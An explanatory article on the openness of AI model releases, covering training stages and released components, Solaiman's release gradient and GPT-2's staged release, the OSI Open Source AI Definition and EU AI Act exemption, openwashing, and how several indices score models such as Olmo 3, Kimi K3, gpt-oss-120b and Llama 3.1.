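# Openness of frontier AI models and datasets: how it is measured, who releases them, and the arguments over release

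## What can be released when a model is published

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, computes its answers from billions or trillions of numbers called weights. An automatic process called training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts a large body of text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

AI developers differ in how much of a model they publish. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, let people use their leading models over the internet but keep the weights private, so these models are closed. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, lets anyone download the weights of Kimi K3, which makes it an open-weight model. Olmo 3 is fully open because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the weights, training data, training code and documentation. People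 call both Kimi K3 and Olmo 3 "open", although the Olmo 3 release contains far more.

### What each stage of training produces

Work on a model starts with data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step for a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The team collected text from the web and from academic PDFs, removed duplicates, and ended up with a pool of 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They drew the mix for the first stage of training, about 6 trillion tokens, from this pool, and some of that text went into the model more than once. They published both the pool and the mix, so readers can compare the text used in training with the text that was available.

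Anyone with the dataset can search it for private information, copyrighted books, or questions from a test on which the model later did well. With Olmo 3, researchers can also trace a chain of reasoning in the model's output back to documents in the training data. To get a model from the dataset, they would still have to train one. Training the larger Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that comes to $2.75 million, excluding most of the experiments that led to the training recipe.

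Developers can also release several kinds of code. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading releases by their completeness, lists the code for cleaning and formatting data separately from the code that trains the model. Someone who has the training code can apply the method to other data, but cannot repeat the original run without the original data. Released code sometimes does not run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that code that depends on a company's internal libraries is largely useless to anyone outside the company.

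Pretraining comes next. The model processes the whole mix, and the software adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token better. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with the developers of 14 open language models, describes pretraining as the most resource-intensive stage. For Olmo 3, it took about 47 of the 56 days. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

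During training, the software saves the weights at intervals. *OLMo* (Groeneveld et al., 2024) released more than 500 of these intermediate checkpoints for the first OLMo model, one for every 1,000 training steps, with tools that show which text the model had processed at each step. Researchers can use the checkpoints to see when an ability appears or to restart training from the middle with different data, neither of which is possible with the final weights alone. An exact restart also requires the optimizer states, which are running statistics that the training algorithm keeps alongside the weights.

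Post-training then turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on problems where software rewards correct solutions. Much of the safety training also happens at this stage, including training the model to refuse certain requests. A developer may publish the weights of the base model, the final model or both. Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor of Olmo 3, without its base model.

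With the final weights, a user can run the model on private machines without sending data to anyone, keep the same version for years, examine its internal calculations, and train it further. But the weights do not come with a list of the training data. Many groups have taken open-weight models with undisclosed training data and tried to improve their mathematics by rewarding correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the test questions were already in the training data, meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as rewards for correct answers. Without the dataset, a group has little means of telling whether a higher score came from a better method or from leaked test questions.

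The last stage is evaluation, though in practice developers test throughout. It produces scores, the code that computed them, and documentation: a technical report, a description of the data, and an account of known risks. Documentation lets a reader judge whether the model suits a purpose, and a good report can be very useful to a competitor. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 without the training data. *AI Openness* (OpenUK, 2026) recounts that the documentation was good enough for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to start building its own version within days. But checking the reported scores requires the evaluation code and some access to the model.

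### What people do with the weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change its behaviour, for instance on medical records or on text in a language the developer neglected. It needs far less data and computing power than pretraining, but more memory than running the model. According to *Beyond Release*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, takes at least 810 gigabytes to load at its original precision and 3,250 gigabytes to fine-tune in full. Less demanding methods leave the original weights unchanged. In the best known, low-rank adaptation, the user freezes a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns and trains only a correction to it. The correction is the product of a *d* × *r* table and an *r* × *k* table, where *r* is small. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 and *r* = 16, this cuts the number of values to train from 67 million to about 262,000.

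Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which can make the model's answers worse. The memory needed for the weights is their number times the bytes each one takes. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes and at least 11 H100 chips; at 8 bits it needs 405 gigabytes and runs on eight. Moonshot prepared Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights during training, so its 2.8 trillion weights should take 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the actual download as 1.56 terabytes, presumably partly because the format also stores scaling factors.

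In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually to get a smaller model that behaves like the larger one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one of which has 8 billion weights and runs on a personal computer. Distillation requires only the larger model's answers, not its weights, so closed models can be distilled too. Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusation when Digital Trends reported on the release in *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

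A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning, compression or merging. Few people can make one from the largest models, or even run them. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post for the model of that name, recommends a system with 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish here between availability and access: anyone may download such a model, but in practice most users will rent it from a company that can afford the hardware.

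### Licences and gating

A licence is the legal permission that comes with a file. The weights run just as well for a user who breaks its terms, but a company with lawyers and customers will take it seriously. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, requires a business that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year to have a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Different parts of one release may carry different licences because the usual software terms do not fit data or weights well.

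Gating requires users to accept terms or identify themselves before they can download a model, and the developer may turn some of them away. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gating unreliable for downloadable models, because a researcher who gets the weights can pass them on and the developer has no way to monitor this. She still considers it a useful obstacle. Events since then have shown its unreliability more clearly than its usefulness. Meta offered its first Llama model in early 2023 for research only, and the weights leaked within a week. Gating works better when users access the model through the developer's own servers, since the developer can revoke access.

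### Solaiman's gradient of release

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face proposed replacing the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels, which she based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was a publicly announced example.
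2. Gradual or staged release: the developer publishes the system in steps and uses the time between them to study risks and watch for misuse.
3. Hosted access: people use the model through a website or an app on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney, and can do little beyond typing a request and looking at the result.
4. API access: other people's programs can query the model on the developer's servers. Some developers also offer fine-tuning this way. They can log what users do, limit how much they do and cut them off. OpenAI first released GPT-3 in this form.
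5. Downloadable: the developer hands over the weights but withholds other parts, often the training data.
6. Fully open: everything is available to everyone, without gating. BLOOM, a language model by more than 1,000 volunteer researchers, is one of her examples.

More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their developers have less control over harmful uses. In Solaiman's data, models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, while more powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Kimi K3 is a clear exception.

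The levels do not quite form a single scale. Staged release is a schedule that takes a developer through other levels. When Kimi K3 launched in mid-July 2026, it was available only through Moonshot's website, apps and API; Moonshot released the weights on 27 July. Developers also don't have to release the parts in a fixed order, since they could publish a dataset and withhold the model trained on it. Solaiman acknowledges that the gradient does not capture all the components of a release.

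### The staged release of GPT-2

The standard example of a staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 in four sizes. OpenAI published the smallest, with 124 million weights, at once and held back the rest for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of what followed. The company released the version with 355 million weights in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In May it also published texts generated by all four models, so that others could train people and software to recognise machine-written text. Four research institutions could study the larger models early. Cornell University examined how easily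 people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at what extremists might do with the model.

Staging a release by size is meant to let experience with a smaller model inform the decision on the next. OpenAI continued its release partly because it monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. This evidence was rather weak because, as the company acknowledged, monitoring forums reveals little about governments or organised criminals. Other people could also shorten the delay by replicating the model. Students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its model, partly to show that replication was feasible.

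OpenAI also withheld GPT-2's training data, so the model ended up downloadable but not fully open. A later survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), describes the first release as an attempt to allow time for testing and for society to adapt. It recommends that a neutral board decide who gets early access, because auditors picked by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

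### Four current releases

Developers now release models at most levels of openness. In April 2026, Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, only to a selected group. Alibaba has published many open-weight models but serves its Qwen 3.7 generation only through its cloud, according to OpenUK's July 2026 report. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 with a technical report and some of its infrastructure code, but not the model's complete training data. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) lists the released code.

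| Release | Place on the gradient | Parts that are public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Gated access for a selected group | No weights; no general access |
| Qwen 3.7 (Alibaba) | API access | Use through Alibaba's cloud; no weights |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Downloadable | Final weights, technical report, some infrastructure code |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Fully open | Final weights, intermediate checkpoints, training data, code for data preparation, training and evaluation, training logs, technical report |

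## Open source and open weights: what the definitions require

Moonshot and the Allen Institute both let anyone download their models' weights, but of the two, only the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 meets the main definition of open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American non-profit founded in 1998, published version 1.0 of that definition in October 2024. It also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The European Union's AI Act uses a different test to decide which developers are exempt from certain legal duties.

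### The Open Source AI Definition

For the Open Source Initiative, an AI system is open source if everyone is free to:

- use it for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it for any purpose, with or without modifications.

Permission is of little use to someone who lacks the necessary materials, so the developer must also provide the "preferred form to make modifications". For an ordinary program this is the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. For a machine-learning system, the definition requires three things:

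- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under terms that the OSI approves. These might include intermediate checkpoints and the final optimizer state.
- Code: the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence.
- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data, including any that nobody may share: where it came from, what it covers, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all publicly available data and all data that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get them.

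The developer may require modified versions to carry the same terms as the original. A company that calls only its model or its weights "open source" must still provide the training code and the data information. Most open-weight models therefore do not meet the definition, however permissive their licences are.

The definition has no safety requirements. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* treats responsible development and regulation as a separate discussion. The organisation also takes no position on whether copyright protects weights, so it uses "terms" for weights and "licences" for code.

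### The dispute over training data

A developer can meet the definition without publishing all of the training data. Critics think that this makes the definition fail its own test, and their argument runs like this:

1. An open-source system must come in the form that people need to study and modify it.
2. A model gets its behaviour from its training data, so the data is to a model what source code is to a program.
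3. Without the data, nobody can properly study or modify the model.
4. The definition allows developers to withhold data.
5. A system can therefore meet the definition without giving people the freedoms to study and modify it.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' rights over their software, took this side in October 2024, saying that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless the training data and the scripts for processing it also respected the four freedoms. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, another American non-profit, objected that the public could not reproduce how developers build these systems. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) supports the second premise with the usual argument that weights encode statistical properties of the data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is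 a step forward* supports the definition but still lists training data among the key elements of an AI system.

The OSI accepts the first premise and rejects the second. Programmers write source code line by line, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, often in ways its developers cannot predict or explain. People who want to change a trained model do not necessarily go back to the data. Volunteers who examined existing systems for the OSI rated the code for training and data processing as more important for modification than the data.

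The OSI is mostly right about modification. People routinely fine-tune open-weight models without the original data, and few could afford to repeat the training run if they had it. But some changes require the data. Someone who wants a version of the model that never learned from a particular book has to remove the book from the data and train again.

The critics have a better case when it comes to studying a model. The OSI itself calls training data important for studying modern systems. For example, checking whether test questions leaked into the training data usually requires the dataset. A description of the data would help only if the developer had noticed the leak and mentioned it.

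OpenForum Europe's *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends the data information requirement on this point. People can't simply read a model as they can source code, and the organisation argues that information about the data lets them understand the model and look for unwanted bias. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, made a more modest case in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024), saying that the requirement goes beyond what many supposedly open-source models provide.

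The OSI also points out that many copyright and privacy laws allow a developer to train on data but not to redistribute it. Material in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. If open-source AI could use only data that anyone may redistribute, the OSI expects it would occupy a tiny niche while closed developers trained on everything else. This is a good reason to want a looser definition, but it does not show that people can study a model without its data.

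The OSI sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share open data, which anyone may copy and redistribute. They must say where to find public data that others can inspect online and data that others can obtain or buy. They must describe unshareable data, such as personal information, in detail. On open data, the OSI's answers are stricter than its definition, which requires developers to list publicly available data and its locations but not to supply a copy. Links stop working, so the difference could matter a few years after a release.

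### A model trained on medical records

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records to predict who will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Privacy law forbids the hospital from sharing the records. Under the OSI's definition, the model can still be open source if the hospital publishes the weights, the code and a detailed description of the records.

A second hospital could then run the model, fine-tune it on its own patients, or collect records with the same structure and train a new version from scratch. The OSI uses a very similar example, which illustrates the freedom to modify well. The second hospital could also test the original model on its own patients and find that it misses more cases among women.

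The second hospital would have trouble finding out why. The first hospital may have had too few women in its records, which a good description would reveal, or its doctors may have diagnosed women later without anyone there noticing. The second hospital also could not check whether patients in the test set were also in the training set. If the version it built performed worse, the cause might be a gap in the description or a different group of patients, so "substantially equivalent" would be hard to verify.

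The critics would not require the first hospital to publish its records. The Free Software Foundation accepts that there can be valid moral reasons to withhold medical data. It would still call the application nonfree, although it might excuse using it for work as important as diagnosing disease. Both sides would therefore let the hospital withhold its records, but they disagree about what to call the model.

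The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed group, certifies open software, data and other digital products that help international development, and its standard requires open training data. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, report that by 2025 the group had found no AI system that fully met the standard and only a handful that came close. They suspect the data rule is partly why, because many systems built for public benefit rely on data that their makers cannot release. Experts advising the alliance recommended using the OSI's definition as the test for models. They also wanted developers to release as much data as possible, for instance through open subsets, samples, synthetic records or instructions for gated access.

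The OSI's exception for data that developers cannot share "for explainable reasons" is easiest to justify for medical records. A company that trains a chatbot on web text may withhold its data because it fears copyright lawsuits or wants to keep its methods from competitors. The OSI will not judge whether a particular explanation is good enough, because it reviews legal terms and not individual systems. To meet the definition, the company would still have to publish a complete account of its sources, and few such companies do.

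### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the European Commission includes models that generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Article 53(2) exempts some open models from part of these duties. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, July 2025) explain how it reads the exemption.

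Under the EU AI Act, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, including its capabilities and limitations. The developer does not have to release the training data or training code to qualify, so a model can meet the Act's criteria without meeting the OSI's definition.

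The guidelines list clauses that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users;
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

The developer may not charge for the model, and the Commission counts several indirect arrangements as charging. A model does not qualify if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if people can use it only on the developer's own ad-supported website. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version if the model itself stays free to use. Developers may also verify users' identities for security if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

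The guidelines are less clear about restrictions on harmful uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use beyond attribution and a duty to keep the same or comparable terms. A later paragraph, presumably an exception to the first, permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if those terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The OSI allows no such exception, because its definition covers use "for any purpose". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

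A developer who qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to companies that build the model into their products, or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission keeps these duties because an open licence reveals little about what data went into a model or whether the developer respected copyright.

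The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones and could cause widespread harm. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

The Commission's reasons for the exemption explain this limit fairly well. The Commission expects open models to help research and economic growth, and it regards published weights and information on architecture and use as a form of transparency. Transparency can justify less paperwork, but it does not reduce the danger of a model's capabilities. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* interprets the rule in the same way. Developers of systemic-risk models must test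 them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Preventing theft achieves little once anyone can download the weights, but the other duties make as much sense for an open-weight model as for a closed one.

People who fine-tune someone else's model rarely take on these duties. The Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if their changes are significant, which roughly means using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

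### Four models under both definitions

The results below apply the text of the definitions to each release. Neither the OSI nor the Commission has certified them.

| Model | Licence | Open Source AI Definition | EU exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Meta's own | Fails on licence, training code and data information | Fails on licence and training compute |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | Fails on training code and data information | Appears to qualify |
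| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Moonshot's own | Fails on licence and data information | Fails on licence |
| Olmo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Apache 2.0 | Appears to meet it | Appears to qualify |

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release to "request a license from Meta". Very few companies are that large, and the clause doesn't apply to companies that pass the limit later. The Commission nevertheless lists this kind of clause as disqualifying. All users must also "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy", which prohibits certain uses and so conflicts with the OSI's freedom to use a system for any purpose.

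Llama 3.1 405B would not get the EU exemption even if its licence qualified. Meta reported that training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. Meta restricted Llama 4 further by withholding the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is open-weight but not open source, because OpenAI described the training data only in general terms and did not publish the training code. Its licence does meet the requirements for open source. Linåker and colleagues note that OpenAI released the model in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that the OSI approved long ago. Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence, with no user cap and no list of forbidden uses.

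The remaining condition for the EU exemption is the amount of computation used to train the model. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights active for each token, times the number of training tokens. About 5.1 billion of gpt-oss-120b's weights are active for each token, so it would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Olmo 3 32B, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion training tokens, comes to roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 12% of the threshold.

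Kimi K3 does not qualify as open source because its license requires companies that sell model access and have revenue above $20 million a year to "enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI". The clause does not cover products that merely contain the model as a feature, or services that pass requests on to another host, according to exceptions quoted in The Indian Express. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, call the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies that run K3 for their own purposes should still be able to do so for free.

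This is close to the Commission's example of a separate commercial licence for a specific use. K3 may also exceed the threshold for systemic risk. Digital Trends reports that it has 104 billion active weights, and at that size about 16 trillion training tokens would be enough to reach the threshold.

The K3 licence's branding clause is harder to classify because it resembles both attribution requirements, which the Commission accepts, and restrictions that depend on the number of users, which the Commission objects to. An earlier version, in the July 2025 licence for Kimi K2, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name. Stefano Maffulli, who led the OSI when it wrote the AI definition, raised that version on the OSI's mailing list for licence questions in *A new kind of badgeware license?* (2025), where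 "badgeware" means software that must carry its maker's name.

Olmo 3 is a fully open model, so it has all the required parts, and its weights are under Apache 2.0. The OSI's volunteers found that the first OLMo model met the definition and that Llama 2 did not. They thought BLOOM, the volunteer-built model that Solaiman classed as fully open, would probably meet it with different legal terms.

### Openwashing

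Critics accuse developers of "openwashing" when they market a model as open but withhold what makes openness valuable. Smith and colleagues use the term when developers withhold the parts outsiders need to examine or reuse a system, but present it as open to influence customers, lawmakers and regulators. Linåker and colleagues apply it to models that developers call "open source" despite restrictive licences. In both cases, the developer gets the goodwill attached to open-source software without giving users the freedoms they expect from it.

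Meta called Llama 3.1 open source when it released the model in July 2024. It could reasonably defend using the term despite the missing training data, because the OSI had not yet published a definition for AI, and people still disagree about how much data a developer must disclose. This defence is weak against complaints about the licence, because the OSI's definition for software had long ruled out discrimination against particular users or fields of work.

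According to The Indian Express, Moonshot similarly promised at launch to release K3 under an open-source licence, then used a custom licence instead. Graham and Xu find its wish to earn money understandable, since training such a model is expensive and other companies would otherwise collect much of the revenue from hosting it. But Moonshot could have given the same reason for a custom licence without promising an open-source one.

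The charge does not fit every developer who publishes only part of a model. OpenAI, for example, accurately described gpt-oss as "open-weight". A developer who publishes weights under a restrictive licence gives outsiders more than one who publishes nothing. Critics who attack partial releases but not closed models give companies a reason to keep the next model closed. Moonshot began publishing weights after its first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted little interest.

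Smith and colleagues point out that large technology companies and standards bodies have much of the power to decide what "open" means, and that their choices affect regulation and liability. A model whose developer withholds the medical records it was trained on can satisfy the OSI, but would still be nonfree to the Free Software Foundation. Both organisations, however, reject licences that cap the number of users or ban certain uses. In the EU, calling a model with such a licence open source should not give its developer any legal advantage, because the exemption depends on the licence's terms.

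## How models are scored for openness

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B both fall short of the Open Source AI Definition, although gpt-oss-120b has a much more permissive licence. The definition is a pass-or-fail test and cannot capture this difference, so three other schemes grade partial releases. The Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes, the European Open Source AI Index judges each part of a release separately, and the Artificial Analysis Openness Index adds up points into a score out of 100. The three schemes sometimes rank models differently.

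### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) divides a release into 17 components and assigns them to three classes. Each class requires everything in the classes below it. The framework comes from LF AI & Data, the AI branch of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source software.

| Class | Components it adds | What they let people do |
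|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card (sample outputs optional) | Run, change and redistribute the model, and build products on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Code for training, inference and evaluation; evaluation data; supporting libraries and tools | Understand the training process and check the reported test scores |
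| I, Open Science Model | Research paper, training datasets, data preprocessing code, intermediate checkpoints (metadata optional) | Audit the whole process and reproduce a similar model |

A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, test results and risks. A data card gives summary statistics and other details of a dataset. Inference means running a trained model to get answers.

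To find a model's class under the framework, an assessor lists the components the developer has published and checks the licence on each. The licence must let anyone use, study, modify and redistribute the component for any purpose, and it must suit the type of component. Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Weights should preferably have a data licence, but a software licence such as Apache 2.0 is acceptable. The model gets the highest class for which every required component has been published under a licence that passes.

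A Class I model must come with its training datasets, but these may carry any licence or none, so people may be able to inspect the data without having the right to redistribute it. Volunteers working with the Open Source Initiative suggest treating the Open Source AI Definition as a threshold within the framework's classes. It would fall between Class II and Class I, because the definition requires the code that processed the data, which the framework asks for only in Class I, but not the data itself.

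Developers can grade their own models with an online tool that produces what LF AI & Data calls a "self-service score", and they publish a machine-readable file that lists each component with its licence. A false claim is easy to expose if someone compares the file with the release. When the tool was new, it had not identified any model that met the highest standard, according to The Stack's *Linux Foundation tool reveals the truth about "open" AI models*.

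### The European Open Source AI Index

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University in the Netherlands founded the European Open Source AI Index, and a small team of academics and volunteers maintains it. The index covers instruction-following generative models that their makers call open. For a family of models, the team judges the largest model in the latest version.

Assessors for the European Open Source AI Index mark a model as open, partial or closed on each criterion and link to the evidence. Training data is marked open if outsiders can inspect all of the sources, partial if they can inspect some, and closed if they can inspect none. Licensing is marked open only if licences approved by the Open Source Initiative cover everything, including the data and the training code. An approved licence on the weights alone earns a partial mark. Anyone can propose a correction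 in the index's public repository.

In August 2026, the index's website listed 12 criteria:

- Availability: pretraining data, post-training data, base model weights, final weights, training code.
- Documentation: description of the code, description of the hardware and training setup, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, model card, datasheet (a structured description of the data).
- Access: licences.

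In December 2025 it still had two more, for an API and for a packaged version that programmers can install easily. *Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) explains that the team judges pretraining and post-training data separately because developers often publish the fine-tuning data and withhold the rest.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom. The World Press Freedom Index ranks countries by combining separate judgements about matters such as the law and the political situation. To learn why a country ranks low, readers have to look at those judgements, and Dingemanse and Liesenfeld want people to read their own openness index the same way.

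### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests and compares AI models, launched its index in December 2025. It awards 0 to 3 points for each of six components, based on what the developer has made public:

- Access to the weights: 3 points if anyone can download them. A closed model gets 2 if an API shows all of its output, 1 if the API hides some, such as the model's raw reasoning, and 0 if there is no API.
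- Licence on the weights: 3 points for no meaningful limits, 2 for some limits but no duty to credit the developer, 1 if commercial users must give credit, and 0 if the licence bans commercial use.
- Access to the data: 3 points for all of it, 2 for a full description and a substantial part of the data, and 1 for a partial description. For pretraining data, a substantial part means more than 1 trillion tokens.
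- Licence on the data: the same scale as for the weights, with 0 if the developer released no substantial data.
- Disclosure of the method: 3 points for all key technical details, 2 for some of them, and 1 for the basic architecture.
- Training code and tools: 3 points for a complete training pipeline that companies may use, 2 for one they may not, and 1 for naming openly available frameworks.

The company scores pretraining and post-training data separately and averages the two. It then adds the six component scores *s*₁ to *s*₆ and rescales the total:

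index = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅ + *s*₆) / 18

At launch, Olmo had the top score, 89. Nemotron Nano 9B v2, a 9-billion-weight model from the chip company Nvidia, scored 67. The table gives their component scores alongside those of gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 405B. An asterisk marks an unofficial value obtained by applying the published rules.

| Component | Olmo 3 | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 405B |
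|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weights: licence | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Data: access | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1* |
| Data: licence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0* |
| Method: disclosure | 3 | 3 | 1–2* | 2* |
| Method: code and tools | 3 | 1 | 0–1* | 0–1* |
| Total out of 18 | 16 | 12 | 7–9* | 7–8* |
| Index | 89 | 67 | 39–50* | 39–44* |

The values for Llama 3.1 405B mostly follow those that Artificial Analysis gave Llama 3.3 70B, a later and smaller model from Meta. The scores for gpt-oss-120b are given as ranges because it is unclear how to read the rules. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the model card, names the software framework used in training and has a section on post-training. A generous assessor might give two more points for this than a strict one. Artificial Analysis describes OpenAI's disclosure beyond the weights and licence as minimal, which suggests the lower end of the ranges.

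The company does not treat a score of 100 as a target. It accepts that safety, competition and the law can be good reasons to withhold something, and that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores companies out of 100, but it measures disclosure. Its 100 indicators cover how a company builds its model, what the model can do, and what happens after release. A company can earn points by describing its data or computing power without letting anyone download anything, so a company with a closed model can score well.

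The average score in the index's 2025 edition was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM came first with 95, but its Granite models are only around 70th of about 120 entries in the European index's August 2026 list. Both results can be true because a company can disclose a lot about a dataset without releasing it.

In *MusGO*, Batlle-Roca, Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) criticise the transparency index because outsiders cannot examine or contest its individual data points. They prefer the European approach, in which anyone can follow the link behind a mark and appeal against that mark, and they adapted it to music-generating models.

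### Four models under three schemes

The next table compares the same four models under all three openness schemes, with asterisks used as before. The positions in the European Open Source AI Index come from its August 2026 list, which appears to run from most to least open. They are approximate because some models seem to be tied.

| Model | Model Openness Framework | European Open Source AI Index | Artificial Analysis |
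|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Appears to meet Class I* | 4th | 89 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | No class* | Not listed; probably between Olmo and gpt-oss* | 67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Class III at most* | About 60th | 39–50* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No class* | About 90th | 39–44* |

Olmo 3 leads in every column. It should qualify for Class I because it comes with its training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, logs and a detailed report, according to *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, the launch post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. A strict assessor would still want to check that the release includes the optimizer states. The European index's *OLMo* entry covers a slightly later version, Olmo 3.1. It is listed fourth but may well be tied for second, since the entries from second to fifth are in alphabetical order. Artificial Analysis deducts two points because people who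 use Olmo's data must give credit. That requirement makes no difference under the Model Openness Framework, which accepts data under any licence.

Nemotron Nano 9B v2 changes rank the most between the two systems. It is second under Artificial Analysis' rules because Nvidia published more than a trillion tokens of training data and a full account of its methods. Artificial Analysis deducts only one point out of 18 for limits in the licence on the weights. The Model Openness Framework requires a licence that allows any use, so the same limits probably keep the model out of every class. gpt-oss-120b may therefore rank above it under the framework, even though OpenAI published none of that model's training data.

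Nvidia's model would probably score better than GPT OSS in the European Open Source AI Index. It should get an open mark for its weights and partial marks for both kinds of data, while the index's *GPT OSS* entry lists no evidence for data, training code or code documentation. Nvidia's licence would lower its score on one of the 12 criteria.

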